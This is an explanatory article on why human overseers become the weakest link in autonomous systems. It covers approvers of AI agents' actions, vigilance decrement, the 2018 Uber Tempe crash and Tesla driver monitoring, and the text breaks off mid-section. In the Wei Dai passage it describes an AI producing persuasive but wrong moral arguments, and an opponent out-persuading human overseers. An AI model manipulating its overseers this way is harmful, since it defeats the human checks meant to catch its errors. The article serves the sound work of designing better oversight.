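# Protecting people from becoming the weakest link in autonomous systems

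## How a person becomes the easiest route to harm

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan and act through tools such as files, email or payments. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe the authority that people delegate to such systems as a range. At the low end the software only recommends, further up it takes reversible actions once somebody approves, and at the top it changes things directly. Software that scores a job applicant or marks a suspect region on a brain scan sits at the low end, but it raises many of the same problems.

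Almost all of these systems depend on people to watch the machine, approve what it proposes, act on its advice or work beside it, and organisations often count those people as a safety measure. Some are assigned to human oversight, which means monitoring a system and intervening to reduce harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, observe that people in many fields now regard oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. When the job demands more than human attention, judgement or bodies can manage, the person becomes the easiest way for harm to get through, either by accident or because an attacker has noticed the weakness.

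### Five places around a machine

A watcher monitors a machine that mostly works and steps in when it fails, like a driver whose car is steering itself. An adviser's client receives a recommendation and decides what to do with it, like a radiologist whose software flags a possible haemorrhage. An approver answers yes or no before the system acts, for example when an agent asks to delete a folder or send a payment. A target of deception is anyone an attacker tries to mislead to get past the technical defences, sometimes through the machine itself. A bystander shares a road or factory floor with the system, usually without having agreed to it.

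Zhu and Cai distinguish bystanders and other affected people from whoever delegates authority to the system and from the operator who approves, monitors or takes over. Affected people can bear the consequences without having done any of this, so they need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. For example, a confirmation prompt that may stop a delivery company's operator from making an expensive mistake is never shown to pedestrians.

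One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also reports its faults is both client and overseer. Sometimes the roles conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates but must also correct a hiring program's unfairness, and can do so only by inviting people the program ranks lower.

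Engineers describe a person as in, on or over the "loop", depending on how close the person is to the machine's decisions. The loop is the cycle in which a system observes, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each action. A person on the loop monitors the machine as it runs and steps in on exceptions. A person over the loop sets goals and reviews aggregate results, for example by checking every month whether a hiring program rejects one group more often than another. Gaube and colleagues instead divide oversight by time and purpose. "Real-time" oversight changes or stops single outputs before harm occurs, which covers most of what people do in or on the loop. "Systemic" oversight, the nearest match to "over the loop", uses data from days or weeks to retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts.

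Each position has a drawback. A person in the loop has more work with every action the machine takes. At 400 requests an hour, an approver has nine seconds for each. A person on the loop may have almost nothing to do for hours, then have to notice a problem unprompted. A person over the loop sees the pattern only after some of the harm has happened. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and that developers may need to build containment before deployment.

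### What "weakest link" means

The weakest link is the part of a system through which harm comes most easily, given the defences on the other parts. A help-desk clerk who does the job as well as ever can therefore become the weakest link when programmers fix the software flaws that attackers used to prefer.

"Most easily" means different things for accidents and attacks. An accident can happen by any route, so the risks add up. Engineers who analyse accidents with fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) look for cut sets, groups of failures that together are enough to cause the accident. They multiply the probabilities within each cut set, because every failure in it has to happen, and then add the results across cut sets. According to PTC's *Cut Set Summation*, a page from a software manual, this sum is acceptable when the probabilities are small but can exceed 1 when they are large.

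In an invented example, a collision can happen by three independent routes, with yearly probabilities of 1, 2 and 5 in 1,000. The total yearly probability of a collision is about 8 in 1,000. If the most likely route is through an inattentive driver, the driver is the weakest link, but closing the other two routes would still remove about three eighths of the risk.

Strengthening one part of a system might do nothing to stop an attacker who has an easier way in. Suppose it costs $1 million to break a company's encryption, $50,000 to find a flaw in its software and $200 to fool an employee over the phone. An attacker can break in for $200, even if the company doubles the strength of its encryption. If better procedures raise the cost of fooling the employee to $60,000, the attacker will use the software flaw instead, for $50,000. The employee is no longer the weakest link, and spending more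 on those procedures is wasted until the company makes its software harder to break into.

The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models this idea mathematically. If two people put efforts *x*₁ and *x*₂ into a defence, its reliability may depend on the sum of the efforts, on the larger one, or on the smaller one, min(*x*₁, *x*₂). The minimum applies to a city wall, for example, when its lowest point decides the siege. The person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost then sets the system's reliability, since nobody gains by working harder than the least careful participant. An approver who spends an hour a day on careful reading and gains nothing personally from it fits this description fairly well. When costs differ between people, adding more people makes a system that depends on the smallest effort less reliable.

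In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman argues that the metaphor is misleading because competent engineers never build security as a chain. A house has locks and also a burglar alarm. A payment-card scheme logs transactions so that its operators can spot a cloned card and block it after a few uses. If one layer is broken, the others still work. This argument is correct for well-designed systems. In the cut-set arithmetic, the probability of a burglary that requires both a broken lock and a dead alarm is the product of the two failure probabilities. But the chain metaphor is accurate when an agent's payment leaves the account the moment a tired person clicks "yes" and no one can recall it, because there is no other safeguard after that person.

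### How much harm gets through

A simple formula gives the stakes:

harm that remains = dangerous actions × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of dangerous events that a person or an automated check stops. Suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous actions a day. An approver with a catch rate of 90% lets 1 through. An approver with a catch rate of 15% lets through 8.5. Over 250 working days that is 250 harmful actions against 2,125. (Both rates are invented, though experimenters can measure real ones by planting known dangerous requests among ordinary ones.)

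Reducing the number of dangerous actions deserves as much attention as improving the approver. If developers cut dangerous actions from 10 a day to 1 and keep the poor approver, who catches 15% of them, 0.85 a day get through, which is slightly better than keeping all 10 and finding the excellent approver. Combining checks also helps if they miss different actions. If an automated filter catches 90% of the 10 actions and the poor approver catches 15% of the rest, 10 × 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.85 a day get through. If the approver can catch only what the filter already stops, the approver adds nothing and 1 a day gets through.

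The formula treats every dangerous action as equally harmful. It also treats the catch rate as a fixed trait of the person, although the rate may well fall as requests multiply or real dangers become rarer, and an attacker will choose the actions the person is most likely to miss. It also leaves out false alarms, in which someone stops a harmless action. If the agent takes 990 harmless actions alongside the 10 dangerous ones, an approver who blocks 5% of the harmless ones interrupts legitimate work about 50 times a day, which few employers will tolerate for long.

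### Human error and human safety problems

To call a person the weakest link is to describe how a system is arranged, which an engineer can do before anything goes wrong. "Human error" is usually a conclusion investigators reach after an accident, about something a particular person did or failed to do. A person can be the weakest link without making a mistake. The approver with nine seconds per request may use them as well as anyone could, and a bystander on a pavement has no task to get wrong. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has long argued that a finding of human error should start an investigation rather than end it, because the useful question is why the action made sense to the person at the time.

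Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, uses a similar name, "human safety problems", for a different idea. Machine-learning systems can behave badly on inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of this weakness. People formed their moral intuitions in a narrow range of circumstances, and AI could give them so much power, or such strange choices, that their moral judgments would be close to random. An AI sincerely trying to help might produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai also points out that someone trying to manipulate people can easily check whether it worked, whereas a defender must first tell manipulation apart from useful information.

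One objection to the idea was that explicit reasoning should let people notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but doubted that this would work against an opponent much better at persuasion than any human.

Measuring a catch rate requires already knowing which actions are dangerous, as when an approver misses the deletion of a folder the user wanted to keep. Dai worries that even a rested, well-informed person with plenty of time might sincerely approve the wrong thing. Better interfaces raise the catch rate but do little to address that worry.

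### The dispute over the label

Security writers have called people the weakest link for decades. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Human Factor*, a chapter of *Secrets and Lies*, that people "often represent the weakest link in the security chain". Kevin Mitnick, who had gone to prison for computer intrusions, titled the opening chapter of a book on deception *Security's Weakest Link*. In it, he recalls telling the US Congress that it was often possible to get passwords out of companies by pretending to be someone else.

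The best-known reply is *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), which drew on 139 questionnaires about passwords, about half of them from employees of one technology company, followed by interviews with 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down in some form, and the other half left the question blank. The interviews showed that people wrote passwords down because the company made them change passwords every month, for several systems at once, and they could not remember them. Half of the respondents had tried linked passwords, such as a name followed by 1, then 2, then 3, but these were easier to mix up, so people wrote them down too.

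Hardly anyone had explained to these users how attackers crack passwords, and one user thought a wife's maiden name was a safe choice. Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. Security staff decide that users are careless, so they tell them little and impose stricter rules. Those rules demand more effort, so users work around them, and the staff take this as confirmation of their view. At the construction firm, where the threats were obvious, people took exemplary care of their passwords.

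The study relies on self-reports, mostly from people in two companies, and did not count break-ins, so it can't show how much the stricter rules weakened security. But carelessness itself is hard to blame, since the same kind of people behaved well when they saw a reason to and the task was manageable.

Resilience researchers, who study how ordinary work goes right, raise a different objection. Two of the best known, Erik Hollnagel and Dekker, stress how often people rescue systems by improvising around faults that no designer foresaw. Accident files record the times people failed but omit most of these rescues, so anyone who reads only the files will underestimate people. Sterz and colleagues, reviewing research on oversight of AI, call the results mixed because critics have found little evidence that people and machines reliably decide better together, but there are documented cases of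 operators catching a machine's errors.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Schneier and Mitnick describe where attackers get in, probably correctly, while Adams and Sasse explain why attackers can get in there. Calling people the weakest link does harm when someone mistakes that description for an explanation and orders more training.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions under which people can rescue systems, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met to a degree that suits the context.

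Causal power means that the person can change the outcome. This may require a stop button for a factory robot, but for a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the admissions officer can disregard the ranking. A broken stop button is what they call a pseudo-option, and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do.

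Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues count a reflexive slap at the stop button as self-controlled, but not the overseer of a fleet of driverless vehicles whose work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Self-control therefore depends on the design of the job as well as on character. Finally, having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees an admissions program may be qualified in every other way and use the role to do harm. Ordinary incentives can also spoil intentions. People who must file a report each time they overrule the machine may stop overruling it.

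As with the lowest point of Varian's wall, the weakest condition determines how effective a person can be. Excellent information doesn't help someone whose stop button doesn't work. Many philosophers also require power, knowledge and self-control before they hold a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues can summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some support for this link. It reports a drone oversight experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal connection between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. The finding concerns perceptions, but an employer who makes someone responsible without giving them a meaningful choice should expect something similar.

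The conditions are conceptual, and words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" deliberately leave the thresholds open. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses ideas from work psychology to try to make the conditions more practical. According to the paper, designers cannot remove bad intentions, but they can make the work motivating enough that good intentions are more likely.

How much an overseer needs also depends on the purpose of the oversight. Gaube and colleagues name three aims, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, which requires knowing what is happening at that moment. In error detection, a person has to spot a bad output from a system that is still running normally, then judge whether to override it. In synergy, person and machine together do better than either would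 alone. This requires the person to intervene when outputs are wrong and leave correct ones alone, so false alarms matter as much as misses.

People and machines can sometimes do better together than either would alone. Sterz and colleagues cite a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the correct one. If the set has only one answer, the machine goes ahead, and if it has several, a person picks among them. On some tasks, people who chose from the restricted set were more accurate. The method works by giving people a smaller and better question rather than asking them to watch everything.

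### Removing the hazard before warning about it

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a order called the hierarchy of controls. They first try to remove the hazard or replace it with something less dangerous. If that is impossible, they put a guard between the hazard and the person. They rely on warnings, procedures and training only after that, because a warning works only if somebody notices it, understands it and acts on it in time. Removing the hazard leaves nothing to watch for, and a sound guard works even when people are tired or distracted.

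For an AI agent that only needs to read invoices, removal means withholding the company's payment credentials. A guard might be a spending cap that the agent cannot lift, or a delay during which anyone can reverse a transfer. The request for approval comes last. It makes the action wait for an answer, as a guard might, but its protection depends on the attention of the person answering. Zhu and Cai write that software that runs laboratory instruments, if restricted to a list of permitted procedures and fitted with interlocks, may deserve more trust than a seemingly less consequential agent with unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

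*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies the same thinking to conversation. A child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave. The chatbot could avoid this danger by specifying a microwave-safe bowl at the start. Bajcsy and Fisac would require an AI system to keep people safe under any conceivable human behaviour, including mistakes. They acknowledge that a machine that plans for the worst people might do is often too cautious to be useful, a problem engineers know from robots and aircraft.

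Human oversight is meant for the risk that remains after hazards have been removed and guarded against. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, rests on this reasoning. In practice, people are often relied on before the hazards have been dealt with. University of Illinois course slides reproduce an account of a worker's death inside the working area of an industrial robot. The worker had taken a robotics course, received instructions on the job and been warned by colleagues about entering that area. The account attributes the death to workers' growing failure to recognise the hazards of robots, but it also mentions that the safety rail surrounded the robot on only two sides.

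## Watching a machine that rarely fails

Someone who supervises a self-steering car has to notice when something is wrong, work out what it is and act before the car hits anything. People tend to get worse at this as the car becomes more reliable, because they have almost nothing to do for hours and then have to do a great deal with little notice.

### How attention slips

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from such studies that even highly motivated people can watch effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on the display.

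A bored watcher also loses situation awareness, the understanding of what a system is doing, what that means and what will probably happen next. People who run a chemical plant by hand build this understanding as they work. Bainbridge noted that they may come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process, so they start with predictions and partly formed decisions as well as readings. A watcher who has to act at once doesn't have those predictions and decisions to work from.

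Drivers have only seconds to take over from the automation. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, cite research suggesting that 8 to 10 seconds is enough to do so comfortably. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels 160 to 200 metres in that time. A driver whose mind has wandered must look up, find the hazard and understand it before braking, whereas an attentive driver would already have done most of this.

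### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The core of the argument has five premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. They leave the operator with the rest, and also with watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state, and people keep these only by using them.
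3. Automation removes the everyday work in which people used them.
4. When an operator has to take over, something unusual is probably wrong, so the job needs more skill than ordinary control does.
5. Nobody can watch an uneventful display effectively for long.

Automation therefore leaves the operator with a job that only someone already controlling the process could do well. Bainbridge also found it ironic that engineers install a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, then ask a person to check its decisions. The person can't follow these decisions in real time and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

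The third premise is the easiest to attack, because employers can give operators practice again. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or train on simulators. But simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, and the most reliable systems may need the most expensive training, since their operators get the least practice at work. Alarms help with the fifth premise, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log helps less than managers hope, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

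The argument implies that a designer who automates a plant can't count on operators catching faults at the old rate. Automation can still make the system safer overall if it reduces dangerous faults by enough to outweigh the fall in the catch rate.

In some ways, cars fit the argument better than power stations. Drivers have no control-room colleagues, usually no simulator training, and much less time to react. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it took. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the system.

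### Rare things are easy to miss

A watcher can miss a rare event in the first minute, before boredom sets in. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

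The effect gets stronger as targets get rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found the same weakness in professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for road hazards.

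*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) gives more reason for hope. When targets are rare, people speed up, and many of their misses are hasty responses that they will correct if given the chance. This could help a baggage screener, who can call a bag back, but not a driver at 45 miles an hour. The cause of the misses may also differ on the road. People searching a still image seem to give up too early, whereas *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses in moving scenes to the strength of signal a person needs before registering a target.

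*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets more often, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

### Who has to watch at each driving level

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the car and the person divide the work.

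| Level | What the car does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns the driver or brakes briefly | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, all the time |
| 3 | Drives itself in set conditions | Nobody while it drives, but someone must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives itself in set conditions and can stop safely without help | Nobody, within those conditions |
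| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Nobody |

A car's automation level indicates how much supervision it requires, not how well it drives. The owner of a Level 2 car must watch constantly even though the car may go months without a mistake, while a Level 3 car that handles only slow motorway traffic lets its owner look away. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Level 2 despite its name. In April 2026, Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* listed Mercedes's Drive Pilot, authorised on certain roads in California and Nevada, as the only system above Level 2 available to American consumers.

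People confuse the levels in practice. Bloomfield and colleagues mention truck drivers who used Level 2 features as if they were Level 3 and stopped paying attention. A test operator in a prototype driverless car faces the same demands as a Level 2 driver, however advanced the prototype is.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's logs and cabin video.

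| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone in the centre console. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. The car is doing 44 mph. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other". Each switch discards the record of her movement. |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve. An attentive driver could now be expected to see her. |
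| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will stay in the next lane. |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time. |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second. |
| About 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software starts a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel. The car is doing 39 mph. |

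The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch where the crash later happened. According to the NTSB, neither tiredness nor inexperience played a part. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training and had since driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB's review of earlier research suggests that this experience may have made things worse, because people are poorer at detecting failures in machines that rarely fail. The review uses the term "automation complacency" for paying too little attention to such a machine.

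Uber had left the operator as almost the only protection. Its engineers added the one-second delay because false alarms might have made the car brake violently and unnecessarily, and they gave the operator no alert when the delay began. If the maximum braking the software was allowed to use could not prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to make the crash less severe. It also could not account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crossing might intend to cross the road, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

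The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off in autonomous mode, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle, a standard Volvo also either avoided the collision or slowed down a lot.

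About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. The second operator had recorded unusual events and could also notice a hazard or see that the other operator was watching television. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's unsafe crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That finding is sound, but the operator would have had to spot the pedestrian unprompted. An operator who waited for the software to recognize the emergency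 would have had 1.2 seconds, compared with the 8 to 10 seconds that Bloomfield and colleagues cite.

### How driver monitoring works

The oldest method of monitoring drivers measures torque, the slight twisting force that a hand puts on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects none for a set time, the car issues a reminder. Torque shows only that something is pulling on the wheel, which could be the hand of a driver reading a phone or a weight the driver has attached.

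Newer cars point a camera at the driver's face, usually with infrared light so it works at night. Software estimates where the driver's head and eyes are pointed and times how long the driver looks away from the road. It can also check for drooping eyelids. A camera can't tell whether a driver who is facing forwards is thinking about the road.

Either sensor can trigger escalating alerts, typically a message on the screen, then a chime or vibration, then a louder alarm. If the driver still does nothing, some cars slow to a controlled stop with their hazard lights flashing. A lockout then prevents a driver who has ignored repeated warnings from switching the system back on for a while.

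An alert can come too late to prevent a crash. European Union rules require new cars to warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. In Tempe, such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact, roughly half a second before the last chance to stop. A startled operator might have slowed the car but would probably still have hit the pedestrian. Earlier glances offered a better chance to intervene. In the last three minutes alone, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. A strict lockout triggered by those glances could have ended autonomous driving before the car reached the pedestrian.

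### How well monitoring holds attention

In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated driving systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. In another of its studies, 14 people each drove a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's simpler assistance system, for a month. They learned to respond to the first attention reminder before it escalated, but as they got used to the reminders, they also looked away and did other things more often around the time the reminders appeared.

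Cameras have not solved the problem either. In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two 2024 crashes in which Ford Mustangs using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that the monitoring failed to detect glances away from the road, and that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That may be true, but a monitor can work as designed and still miss the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

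NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called hands-free systems convenience features rather than safety improvements. According to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, Homendy said drivers using automated systems are much more likely than other drivers to focus on phones or screens. Some of that difference may come from the roads and traffic conditions in which people choose to use the systems.

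### Tesla and the regulators in 2025 and 2026

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in the United States because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Four months later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, began examining whether the update was adequate. The agency had found crashes involving cars that already had the update, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

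Two larger investigations concern FSD. NHTSA opened one in October 2025, covering 2.9 million vehicles, after dozens of reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reported that many drivers in these accidents said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. The other covers 3.2 million vehicles and concerns fog, glare and dust. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, which Land Line explains means the agency has enough information to suspect a significant defect. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* adds that regulators found crashes in which drivers received no timely warning that the system's view was impaired. Watching the dashboard doesn't help a driver if the system doesn't detect that it has lost sight of the road.

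Tesla now monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera. Its owner's manual states that this monitoring does not activate when something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, according to Digital Trends. Digital Trends also mentions owners fooling the camera with plastic doll heads. In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act, citing 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, as Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported. He also complained that some cars respond to signs of drowsiness with a message about staying focused while using FSD, which a tired driver could take as advice to switch it on, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*.

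Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 in November 2026. According to the release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the driver-monitoring camera now works more often when drivers wear hats and sunglasses, but monitoring is less strict in the faster driving profiles. Tesla also reports a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. If that holds on the road, drivers will need to intervene far less often, which is the situation Bainbridge worried about.

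Crash records don't yet show how much inattention contributes. The cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) come from partly redacted federal records. Drivers' accounts can also mislead. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California in October 2026, the driver reportedly told police they had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden FSD.

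The United States has no clear federal standard for Level 2 systems, so manufacturers decide how to monitor drivers and regulators step in afterwards. The European Union applies United Nations rules before a car goes on sale. UN Regulation 171 requires Level 2 systems to check that the driver is engaged, escalate their warnings and stop the car if the driver does not respond. The EU has also required a separate distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026. The Dutch vehicle authority gave Tesla's FSD provisional approval in April 2026, and Digital Trends expected an EU-wide vote in December at the earliest. After Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, Tesla offered to sell the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving".

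### Three ways to design the job

Manufacturers can monitor the driver more strictly, guarantee more time to take over, or stop relying on a driver at all.

Stricter monitoring is the cheapest option for cars already in use, and it probably reduces long glances away from the road and sleeping at the wheel. It can't restore the awareness of the road that a driver builds by driving. It also irritates people. If a camera warns drivers for checking a mirror, they have a reason to cover the camera, and the manufacturer has a reason to make the monitoring less strict.

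Level 3 automation relies on guaranteeing the driver time to take over. After a planned request, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it starts to stop by itself. This works well when the car can predict when it will reach its limit, such as the end of a stretch of motorway it is allowed to drive on. But a car can give 10 seconds' warning only of something it recognises 10 seconds ahead, and Uber's software recognised its emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. A Level 3 car must therefore handle sudden hazards alone, even while it waits for the driver to take over, and this requires much of the ability it would need to drive without one.

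Driverless taxis, which now operate in several American cities, have no supervising driver and leave all the driving to the machine within set areas, though their operators keep remote assistants on call. A car that meets an unexpected road closure can stop and send its camera views to an assistant, who might confirm that the road is closed or suggest a way around. The car still steers, brakes and checks the suggested path for obstacles. Some companies also have staff who can take over the driving remotely, usually at low speed, but remote driving depends much more on the data connection than remote assistance does.

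Remote assistants cannot react in time when a pedestrian steps in front of a car. At 45 miles an hour, the car travels 20 metres every second, and an assistant who has just connected knows less about the scene than a distracted driver in the seat. Remote assistance is safe only if the car can wait safely for an answer. That wait can grow when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis encountered many dark traffic lights at the same time, and their requests for confirmation created a backlog that left some of them blocking traffic. An operator that staffs for average demand will have too few assistants during such surges.

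For sudden hazards, the third design is the best of these if the machine is good enough. Until it is, removing the driver also removes some protection, because even a mediocre watcher catches some failures. After the Tempe crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and monitored their attention in real time.

### When inattention usually does no harm

Suppose a car needs its driver to prevent a crash once every 50,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will go about four years before first having to step in, and until then could read a book on most trips without consequence. American police record roughly one crash for every half million miles driven, so without a driver watching, this car would crash about ten times as often. Yet it seems almost perfect to its owner, who may conclude from experience that it doesn't need watching. Only the manufacturer, with data from the whole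 fleet, can see that this is wrong.

A car a hundred times better would need rescuing once every 5 million miles, and most owners would never see it fail. A million of these cars would still have about 2,400 dangerous failures a year, and drivers who caught half of them would prevent 1,200 crashes. At an average of 40 miles an hour, drivers would spend 250,000 hours watching for each crash prevented, and research on rare targets suggests that they would catch fewer than half. It is reasonable to ask for constant attention to the first car, although many people will fail to give it, but asking for it with the safer car does little for safety and mostly determines who is blamed for a crash.

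Whether inattention is a fault depends partly on whether the person could have done the job by trying. Nobody can stop their mind from wandering in the third hour of an empty motorway. Sterz and colleagues would say the job itself has taken away the watcher's self-control. People can, however, decline to stream a television show, drink before driving or put a doll's head in front of the camera. One of the two Ford drivers was drunk and using a phone. The other was looking for a charging station, and the NTSB thought a navigation system had probably distracted that driver, which is a much more ordinary lapse.

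What the company encouraged matters too. Homendy showed the hearing a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed. Asked in December 2025 about texting while using FSD, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said it depended on the surrounding traffic. A driver who takes such hints is still careless, but the manufacturer can foresee the carelessness. A Florida jury also divided the blame in 2025, finding Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash.

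A person can be at fault for a choice even when the designer could predict that some people would make it. Prosecutors later charged the Tempe operator, and the NTSB described the long glances, correctly, as both deliberate distraction and a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber could not have known which operator would watch television, but it had good reason to expect that somebody would. Its video checks had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, even though the checks were infrequent and usually made only after someone reported a possible violation.

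## Following machine advice and losing the skill to check it

A radiologist whose software marks possible haemorrhages has an easier job than a safety driver in one respect. The software gives an answer for every scan, so the radiologist doesn't have to stay alert for hours in case something happens. But the radiologist does have to decide when to disagree with a tool that is usually right, and keep the skill to do so.

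### Why people agree with a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, as when a radiologist sees a bleed but signs the scan off as clear because the software cleared it. Complacency is failing to look properly, as when the radiologist skims whatever the software has cleared and never sees the bleed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained both as problems of how people divide their attention.

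People who see the machine's answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, an effect called anchoring. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation first.

Justified trust can look like automation bias. A doctor who accepts a tool's suggestion because it handles that kind of case better than they do is reasoning well, even when the tool is wrong, so a single mistaken agreement doesn't prove automation bias. An experimenter also needs to know what the doctor would have decided alone and how they respond to correct advice.

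### When deferring is rational and still dangerous

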